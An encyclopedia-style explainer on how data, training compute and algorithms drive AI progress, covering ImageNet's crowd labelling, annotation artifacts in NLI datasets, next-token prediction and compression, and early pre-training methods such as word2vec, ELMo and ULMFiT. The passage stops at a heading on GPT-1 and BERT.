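# Data, computation and algorithms in AI progress, and the move from human-labelled datasets to unlabelled text

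## The three inputs and how a model is trained

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Most AI systems now in wide use, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, are built with a family of machine learning methods called deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Researchers usually attribute the progress of these systems to three inputs: the data the systems learn from, the amount of computation used to train them, and the algorithms that direct the training.

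Buchanan (2020), in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, summarized this account for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called the three components the AI triad. His example was GPT-3, a text-generating model from OpenAI. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them into a smaller set, devised an algorithm with about 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next word, and ran it for days on high-performance computers.

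Buchanan, who wrote the paper for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, remarked that computer scientists had long used the division. Earlier lists support this. *Deep Learning*, a 2015 conference tutorial by Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, gave four ingredients: plenty of data, very flexible models, enough computing power, and "powerful priors", meaning built-in assumptions that help a model generalise beyond its examples. Flexible models and priors both fall under algorithms, so the four ingredients reduce to the same three inputs. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts with algorithmic innovation, data and computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from over 100 experts, still names those three as the drivers of progress.

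### A function with adjustable parameters

A model is a mathematical function that turns input numbers (such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph) into output numbers (such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog"). How it does this depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, also often called weights. In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) compared them to knobs on a machine. The trainer runs an example through the machine, measures the error, turns each knob in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this with other examples until the knobs settle.

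Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts y = w × x. Its single training example has x = 2 and the correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the model outputs 2. Training adjusts w to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct answers. If the loss is the squared error, it starts at (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to w as −16, and the minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. Each step changes w by 0.05 times the size of the slope, so the first step raises w by 0.8 to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 5.76. The slope is then recalculated, and the second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.1. More steps bring w close to 3, where the loss is zero.

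Training a large model uses this procedure, gradient descent, with billions of parameters and a fresh batch of examples at each step. Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the parameters in one sweep backwards through the network. Since a model could do well on its training examples by memorising them, researchers keep some data out of training and measure the loss on that.

Language models read and predict text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a collection of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word, and kept 660 million tokens for testing. At each position, their models assigned a probability to every one of 50,257 possible next tokens. The loss for that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token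 that came next. The loss is 10.8 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, 0.69 if it gives the right token a probability of one half, and zero if it is certain of the right token. Most research on language models tracks the average of this loss over many tokens.

The architecture is the layout of the function, as opposed to the values of its parameters, and people choose it before training starts. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard choice for language until the late 2010s, processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory that learned "gates" update at each step. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, underlies most leading models today. It uses a mechanism called attention, which lets the processing of each token draw directly on the other tokens most relevant to it. As a result, a chip can work on all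 the tokens of a passage at once in training.

### Where the correct answer comes from

In supervised learning, people label every training example with the correct answer, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat, and training brings the model's outputs closer to those labels. In *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a primer for the US Department of Defense, Allen praised the method's performance but warned that enough labelled data can be difficult, slow and expensive to get.

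In self-supervised learning, the training program hides part of the data from the model and uses that part as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. The main example is a language model that learns to predict the next token, which is already in the text.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as choosing a move in a game or solving a mathematics problem, and receives a score called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely, without anyone having to write out the right move or solution beforehand.

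Developers of present-day language models use self-supervised, supervised and reinforcement learning in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns by self-supervised prediction on an enormous and varied body of text. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not been specifically trained to answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards to make it useful. They may use supervised learning on demonstrations written by people, or reinforcement learning with rewards based on human preferences or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training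 and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

### Counting the computation

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to a distance, where the time a journey takes depends on the vehicle. The nearly identical abbreviation FLOP/s measures hardware speed in operations per second, which corresponds to the speed of the vehicle.

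For a language model there is a simple rule for estimating training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Kaplan and colleagues get the six by adding up the operations in the two parts of a training step. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter for each token. Finding the slopes on the way back takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, which brings the total to six.

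OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's paper introducing the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 3.14 × 10²³. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about ten years to complete the training.

The rule's largest omission is the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the passage. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, including it would add about 5% to the computation needed for a prediction in a model that represents each token internally as 1,600 numbers and reads 1,024 tokens at a time. That is small compared with the other uncertainties. Researchers always estimate operation counts rather than measure them directly, as *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) points out,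 and practices differ widely between papers.

Where the architecture is unknown, there is a second route: multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the days they ran, and by a guess at how much of their top speed the training really used. OpenAI tried both routes on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and chip time gave 5 × 10¹⁷, so the two agreed well, though OpenAI cautions that an estimate from chip time can easily be wrong by a factor of two. (GPT-3, eight years later, took more than 600,000 times as much.)

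The formula applies differently to newer model designs and training methods. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so N has to be the number of parameters active for one token. Trinity Large, one of the models in *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. With 17 trillion tokens, its training comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would overstate that about thirtyfold. Reinforcement learning changes the formula's factor of 6, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N operations per token for generating an attempt and 6N for learning from it, for a total of 8N. Running a reference model for comparison adds another 2N, which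 brings the total to 10N.

C ≈ 6ND also means that, with a fixed amount of computation, a developer who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3. Training Qwen3-1.7B took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, close to GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³.

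### What counts as data and what as algorithm

Computation is the easiest of the three inputs to define because it can be expressed as a count. Bengio and colleagues include text, images and synthetic data, which a model or another program has produced, in their definition of data, and they stress quality as well as amount. In 2018, OpenAI also included interactive environments, such as a game in which a model practises. Algorithms include the architecture, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the many smaller choices in the training recipe.

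Algorithms are hard to measure directly, so researchers tend to measure their effect. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the usual approach, which is to pick a level of performance and measure how far the resources needed to reach it have fallen. If the resource is training compute, any improvement that doesn't add to the measured compute is counted as algorithmic, even if it came from something else. Three kinds of improvement cause most of this misclassification.

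An improvement in data quality can count as progress in either data or algorithms. GPT-3's engineers discarded much of the text they had gathered. If a second team had used the same architecture and training procedure on the same number of unfiltered tokens and got a worse model, the difference would lie in the data. But somebody had to invent the program that filtered the text, so it would also be fair to count the improvement as algorithmic.

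Synthetic data also makes data harder to separate from computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that when a large model writes the training text for a small one, or the small one learns to copy the large one's outputs (distillation), the usual accounting covers only the small model's training run. Its example is DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took slightly more compute than training BERT alone. The gain is real for a company that already owns the large model, but much less so for anyone asking what it takes to reach a capability for the first time.

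Kaplan and colleagues treated model size, measured by the number of parameters, as part of "scale", together with data and computation. They found that other features of the architecture, such as depth relative to width, mattered little within wide limits. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, with a model named Chinchilla, concluded that developers should use a given amount of computation to train smaller models on more tokens than Kaplan and colleagues had advised. Epoch AI lists this change among algorithmic innovations, and it does make better use of the same computation, but it also consists of training the model on more data. A model's size also depends partly on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, while the Chinchilla researchers included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference.

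These cases are why there are two terms. Software progress is the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, due to both better algorithms and better data. Algorithmic progress, strictly, is only the part due to better algorithms. Many authors say "algorithmic progress" when they mean software progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that collects the organisation's research, describes gains from algorithms, data quality and training techniques as "often called algorithmic progress". In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured gain may come from better data, though it is not sure that the numbers add up.

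It is hard to separate, after the fact, the effects of better algorithms from those of changes in training data. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares successive generations within the same model family, in the hope that the training data differs less there than between companies. The paper presents this as the closest it could get to a control, which implies that the data still changed.

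The inputs also do not grow independently, because new algorithms come out of experiments, and experiments use computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in pre-training two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimates how much computation was used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year.

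## Training on human-labelled datasets, and its limits

For most of the 2010s, researchers who wanted a program to recognise images, parse sentences or answer questions usually trained it by supervised learning. The steps are much the same in every field. Researchers choose a task, define what each label means, collect examples and pay people to label them. They resolve disagreements between labellers, train a model on most of the examples, and test it on the rest.

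### Building ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that a team then at Princeton University began in 2007. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the meanings in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", "dog" and "mammal" (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009, *ImageNet*). Using meanings as categories avoided a problem in an earlier collection, where the label "bank" could refer to a riverside or a financial institution.

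The team found candidate images by sending each category's synonyms to several search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the team also used longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per category on average, but only about one in ten search results matched the category.

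People had to pick out the good images from the candidates. In *Where have we been?*, a talk on the project's history, Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) recalled that the first plan was to use undergraduates. There were 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, and three people were to check every image. At two images per second, that came to 600 million seconds of work, or about 19 years for one person working without a break. The team turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

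Each worker saw candidate images with the definition of the category and marked the ones that contained the object. Workers made mistakes and also disagreed in good faith. In one example, six people split three to three on whether a photograph showed a Burmese cat. Deng and colleagues therefore had several people vote on each image and varied the number of votes by category. They first collected at least ten votes per image for a sample of images in each category, and used these to calculate how likely an image was to be correct after each pattern of votes. With two votes in favour and none against, the probability was 97% for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". They then collected votes on each remaining image until the probability passed a set threshold. A separate group of people checked a sample of the results and found that 99.7% of the labels were right.

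ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories when the 2009 paper came out. By August 2014 it had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which describes the annual competition that made the dataset famous. The competition used 1,000 of the categories, and in 2012 it supplied 1,281,167 labelled images for training and 50,000 for checking progress. There were also 100,000 test images, whose labels the organisers kept secret. A photograph often contains several objects but had only one official label, so programs could make five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which all five guesses were wrong.

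### AlexNet and the three inputs

The winning systems in 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed visual features and had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, which learned its features from the training images. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives its error as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, but that entry had also trained on extra ImageNet pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues list 16.4% for the team's best entry using only the competition's data. On this fairer comparison, AlexNet still led by almost ten percentage points.

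Data, computation and algorithms all contributed. Most earlier sets of labelled images had held only tens of thousands, and even 1.2 million were barely enough for a network with 60 million parameters. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so the labels supplied about 12 million bits to set 60 million parameters, and the network could easily have memorised its training examples. Cropping each image at random positions and flipping it left to right expanded the data, giving 2,048 overlapping versions of every image.

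The team trained the network on two graphics cards of a type sold for video games, which took five to six days. The network was too big for one card's memory, so the team split it between the two. A version with half as many feature detectors in each convolutional layer, trained on a single card, had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher.

AlexNet's main algorithms were old. Researchers had trained networks by backpropagation since the 1980s, and convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, were also well established. Newer additions made a large network practical. One was a simpler arithmetic unit that outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Networks with these units trained several times faster than networks with the usual ones. Another was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at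 each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others being present. Without dropout the network overfitted badly, doing much better on its training images than on new ones.

Every team in 2012 could train on the same labelled images, so AlexNet's lead came from its algorithms and computation. But earlier datasets were too small to train such a network. The Toronto researchers concluded in a later prologue to their paper that deep networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

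In 2013 the vast majority of entries to the ImageNet classification contest used deep convolutional networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017. A trained human has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. The organisers retired the contest after 2017.

### Labelled datasets for language

Language researchers built datasets in the same way. For the Penn Treebank, built at the University of Pennsylvania in the late 1980s and early 1990s, trained annotators marked the part of speech of about 4.5 million words of American English and the grammatical structure of many of the sentences. SNLI, which Stanford researchers released in 2015, has about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For SQuAD, which Stanford researchers released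 a year later, crowd workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia and marked the words that answered them.

### A new set of labels for each task

Labels made for one task seldom contain the answers for another. The Penn Treebank's labels can be used to train a program to parse sentences, but not to answer SQuAD's questions. Even within ImageNet, the category labels name an object but don't give its position, so when the competition's organisers added a contest in locating objects, they had to pay for new labels. One worker drew a box around an object, a second checked the box, and a third checked that every object had one. By 2012 they had boxes for about 40% of the training images. A later contest required programs to find every object from 200 categories in some 400,000 images. Asking about each category in each image would have taken 80 million answers, so the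 organisers began with broad questions, such as whether the picture contained an animal, and asked about specific categories only where the answer was yes.

Computer-vision researchers reduced this burden by first training a network on ImageNet, then training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. This reused ImageNet's labels, but the new task still needed its own labels.

Labels also cost more when they require more knowledge. Deng and colleagues estimated that it might take five workers to decide whether a picture showed a Burmese cat, and far fewer for a cat of any breed. In their figures, three votes for "Burmese cat" with none against gave less certainty than two for "cat". For some categories, the workers never reached a majority on any image. Extra votes only help if the voters can recognise the subject. Developers have to pay specialists to label a tumour on a scan or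 a flaw in a contract. Annotation companies now recruit these specialists, who are scarcer and more expensive than the crowd that labelled ImageNet.

### Shortcuts in the labels

SNLI's developers showed crowd workers a sentence, usually a photo caption, and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that workers had fallen into habits in how they wrote these sentences. They trained a simple word-counting classifier to predict the label from the worker's sentence alone. This should be impossible, since the label describes how the two sentences relate. The classifier got 67% of the test examples right, while always choosing the most common label would have got 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a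 similar dataset with more varied text, it got 52–54%, against a baseline of about 35%.

To write a false sentence, workers often added "not" or "nobody", or described people as asleep. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog". For sentences that might be true, they often added a purpose. Some of these habits may have come from the example in the instructions. It started with two dogs running through a field, then gave a true sentence about "animals outdoors" and a possibly true one about puppies running "to catch a stick".

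Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which the classifier had got right without seeing the caption, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models, which read both sentences, scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. A model that used only the same clues as the classifier would have failed every hard example, so this model had learned something about the relation between sentences, but its overall score overstated how well it could do the task.

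Testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal the problem, because workers with the same habits wrote those too. Cleaning the data afterwards is also difficult. If the developers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would mark a sentence as *not* a contradiction, which is just as useful a clue. The weakness also persisted after 2018. Bhullar (2023), in *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks*, found it in ELECTRA-small, which had learned from unlabelled text before training on SNLI.

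### New test images, lower scores

A test set can also mislead if researchers use it for years, because they may choose designs that happen to suit its images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. They collected photographs from the same website and period, gave Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions, and assembled 10,000 new test images. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy with a single guess fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

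Overuse of the old test set probably did not cause the drop in accuracy. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had had the most time to adapt to that test set. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the progress was real and that the new images were slightly harder.

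They had tried to prevent this by matching new images to old ones on the share of workers who agreed with the label, since people tend to agree on clear pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in the matching in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Each image had votes from only about ten workers, so its measured agreement was partly due to chance. The new images came from a pool of mostly less clear photographs, so when one scored as well as an ImageNet picture, its score was probably too high by chance. With 40 workers per image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. Correcting for this bias explained all but about 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point fall in accuracy. Most of the fall therefore came from a small difference in how clear the pictures were. The models look less fragile than the original result suggested,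 but an accuracy figure for ImageNet depends heavily on how the test set's builders filtered the images.

### More images with worse labels

Between 2012 and 2017, graphics cards became much faster and vision models much larger, but researchers still trained them on about a million ImageNet pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) attributed this mainly to the lack of a larger human-verified dataset. They tried using unverified labels instead, from an internal Google collection of 300 million images with 375 million labels. A program had assigned the labels using text from web pages, links between pages and user behaviour, and about 20% of them were wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses were labelled "tortoise".

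Training a standard network on these images took 50 graphics cards two months, for only four passes through the data. The researchers then continued its training on ordinary human-labelled datasets and compared it with a network that had learned from ImageNet alone. With a single guess per image, it classified 79.2% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 77.5% for the other network. On COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs, it scored 36.7, compared with 34.3.

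These are modest gains for about 250 times as many images. But when Sun and colleagues repeated the training with 10, 30 and 100 million images, performance grew with the logarithm of the amount of data. Each tenfold increase added about the same number of points, with no sign of levelling off at 300 million. The extra images seem to have mattered more than the wider range of labels, since a network trained on 30 million images did almost as well with about 1,000 categories as with 18,000. Larger networks also gained more from the extra data than smaller ones. This may explain why an earlier study with smaller networks found no further benefit in object detection from 100 million images, though that study's images were also less varied and their labels noisier.

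A program, rather than paid workers, labelled Google's 300 million images, but it still depended on what people had written and clicked on around each picture. Sun and colleagues thought their results were encouraging for methods that learned from images without any labels, but in 2017 most of those methods performed far worse than supervised training.

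## How unlabelled text supplies its own training signal

Someone has to label a photograph "cat", but predicting the next word in ordinary writing needs no added label because the text already contains that word.

### Predicting the next token

At each position in a text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the hidden next token. The probabilities for all possible tokens add up to one, so raising p takes probability away from the wrong tokens.

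The table works through the sentence "The dog barked at the postman" with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The dog | barked | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The dog barked | at | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The dog barked at | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The dog barked at the | postman | 0.10 | 2.30 |

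The five losses add up to 10.82, so the average is 2.16. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Thousands of words can follow "The", and no model could be sure of "dog". For a text with n predicted tokens, the formula is:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first hidden token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on.

Researchers often convert the average loss to perplexity, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. In the example, the perplexity is e^2.16, or about 8.7, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among 8.7 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257, and one that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan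 and colleagues, reports that GPT-1, which OpenAI introduced in 2018, reached a perplexity of 18.4 on a collection of books, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.9. Perplexities are comparable only between models tested on the same text with the same tokens, since guessing the next letter is easier than guessing the next word.

During training, the model's input is always the author's real words up to the hidden token, even if the model would have predicted different words. To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

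### A training target at every token

In next-token prediction, every token after the first is a training target, so a trillion tokens of text provide about a trillion targets without an annotator. An ImageNet photograph, by contrast, had one category label, which several people had to vote on. GPT-1 processes a whole passage at once, but its attention is restricted so that it predicts each token from only the tokens before it. Radford and colleagues trained it on 64 passages of 512 tokens at a time, which gave about 32,800 predictions per step, compared with 64 for a batch of 64 labelled photographs.

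DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, about 26 million times the number of labelled training images in the 2012 ImageNet competition. The model is also trained to predict tokens beyond the next one, which adds further targets. Comparing tokens with images exaggerates the advantage, since many tokens are easy to guess and teach a trained model very little. But annotators' time is no longer the main expense of adding examples, and developers can keep adding them as long as they have text and computation.

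Unlabelled text is text that nobody annotated for training, but people still wrote most of it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumed that writers produced 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earned $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model in every case, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. At the same rates, and with 1.4 tokens per word, 33 trillion tokens would cost around $50 billion if people had written all of them.

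These estimates are probably far too low for carefully written text. Kandpal and Raffel's method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing. The estimates are also replacement costs, not market prices, and most of the writers had other reasons to write. Still, they show how much human work developers got almost for free by collecting text from the web.

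### What good prediction requires

Next-token prediction would be of limited interest if it only taught a model which words tend to appear together. The argument that it can teach more starts from sentences whose last word is hard to predict without some particular knowledge or skill:

- "Nobody remembered where the keys to the cabinet were." The verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer, so the model needs some grammar.
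- "The capital of Norway is Oslo." The grammar allows any city, and only the fact picks out the right one.
- "Tom had nine eggs, dropped two and used three in a cake, which left him with four." The model has to keep track of the eggs and subtract.

A model without the relevant knowledge has to divide its probability among several candidates, so its loss is higher. A large and varied collection of text contains sentences that require many kinds of knowledge, so training a model to reduce this single loss rewards many different abilities.

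Compression is another way to make the same argument. Arithmetic coding turns a model's predictions into a short code for a text. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the example above, "dog" gets a slice 0.02 wide. That slice is then divided among the tokens that could come next, and "barked" gets 5% of it. After "postman", the remaining slice is 0.00002 wide, and specifying a number inside it takes about 16 binary digits (bits). A fixed-length code for 50,257 possible tokens would take 16 bits per token, or 80 bits for the five. A recipient with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the sentence exactly.

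Each token therefore takes about −log₂ p bits, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) adds these terms to get the length of the whole code. This sum is the training loss in different units. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that language model training already has a "maximum-compression objective", and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the link between prediction and compression to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1951. According to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), the language model Chinchilla compressed data much better than standard programs such as gzip, though this comparison doesn't count the size of the model, and the recipient needs the model too.

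When a model is used to compress text, any regularity it has failed to learn, whether a rule of grammar or the name of a capital, adds bits to the compressed text. Describing training as compression makes it easier to see why training favours learning such regularities, but it is not independent evidence that models learn them, because compression and prediction are mathematically the same here.

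One objection is that this incentive may be too weak. Most tokens are fairly predictable from the few words before them, and far fewer require inference. Suppose a model knows that Tom was left with between one and ten eggs but treats each number as equally likely. Its loss on the last word is log 10, or about 2.3. On a page of 1,000 tokens, this adds only about 0.002 to the average loss. A model could therefore reduce its loss a lot by learning surface statistics, such as which words often occur near each other, before it gained much from learning to subtract.

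Experiments with people also show that lower loss does not always mean better understanding. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on text from the web. People did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large, both at naming the next token and in perplexity, yet GPT-2-large probably did not understand the text better than they did. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may do better because they store so much general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly.

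The training objective rewards inference but does not guarantee that a model will learn it. How well a particular model has learned it has to be tested, and in the 2010s researchers mostly did this by checking whether a model trained on raw text did better on labelled tasks.

### From word vectors to whole networks

word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, learned only about individual words. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, gave each word a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and trained these vectors on a prediction task. In one version, the model predicted a word from the four words on each side of it. In the other, called skip-gram, it took one word and predicted its neighbours, with the real neighbours as the correct labels. Mikolov and colleagues removed the most expensive layer of earlier neural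 language models, and could then learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

Words with similar uses ended up with similar vectors, and some relations between words corresponded to simple arithmetic on those vectors. Taking the vector for "King", subtracting "Man" and adding "Woman" gave a result closest to "Queen". Mikolov and colleagues tested this on about 19,500 questions, such as which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". In one comparison, skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. The search for the closest word left out the words in the question, which made the task a little easier.

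Other researchers could use the vectors as inputs to their own models, but each word had the same vector in every sentence. Word vectors also ignored word order. A second paper that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), gave the example of "Air Canada", whose meaning doesn't follow from "Air" and "Canada". The vectors also supplied only the first layer of a model for a new task, and the other layers had to learn from labelled examples.

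Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pre-trained a whole LSTM network on unlabelled text, then used its parameters as the starting point for training on a labelled task (fine-tuning). They pre-trained the network either to predict the next word or to autoencode, which means reading a whole document into one vector and then reproducing the document from that vector.

When classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, an LSTM without pre-training got 13.5% of the test set wrong. Pre-training with next-word prediction reduced the error rate to 7.64% in the paper's results table (8.98% in its text), and pre-training with autoencoding reduced it to 7.24%. Dai and Le suggested that next-word prediction did slightly worse because it was a "short-term objective" that taught the network only to anticipate the next few words, an early form of the worry about surface statistics.

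Dai and Le also experimented with shorter reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Autoencoding the dataset's own reviews left the error rate at 20.3%, but adding 7.9 million unlabelled film reviews from Amazon cut it to 16.7%. The best earlier system, which had learned from 215,154 additional labelled phrases, still did better, at 14.6%. The unlabelled text provided much of the benefit of those labels at far lower cost.

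### Fewer labels for the same accuracy

Two methods from early 2018 made pre-training useful for many more tasks. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They trained LSTMs to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it, then used the networks' internal numbers as word vectors. With older vectors, the nearest neighbours of "play" were mostly words about sport. ELMo matched a sentence about a baseball play with another about sport, and a sentence about a Broadway play with one about actors.

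Adding ELMo to existing models for six tasks cut their errors by 6% to 25%. It also reduced the number of labelled examples needed. On semantic role labelling, which means working out who did what to whom in a sentence, a model with ELMo trained on 1% of the training set did about as well as one without ELMo trained on 10%. However, ELMo's own parameters usually stayed fixed while a separate model, designed for the task, learned from the labels.

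ULMFiT, by contrast, used one network for everything. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, described next-word prediction as a counterpart of ImageNet for language, since a network trained on it could be reused for other tasks. Their method had three stages:

1. They trained an LSTM to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, a total of 103 million words.
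2. They continued the same training on text from the target task, such as film reviews, ignoring the labels.
3. They added new output layers and trained the network to predict the labels.

Fine-tuning too aggressively could erase what the network had learned from Wikipedia. Howard and Ruder therefore changed the layers nearest the input more slowly than those nearest the output. They also began the last stage by training only the final layer, then gradually included the others.

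With 100 labelled IMDb reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When the second stage could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones. On a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, a network trained from scratch needed 20 times as many labels as ULMFiT, or 50 times as many when ULMFiT could also use extra unlabelled articles.

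Pre-training helped less when labels were plentiful. Pre-training on Wikipedia cut the error rate from 10.67% to 5.69% on a set of about 5,500 labelled questions, but only from 5.52% to 5.38% on the full set of 120,000 news articles. *The merits of Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Small Datasets* (2019) found a similar advantage over traditional classifiers on small sets of labelled Dutch book reviews.

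### GPT-1 and BERT

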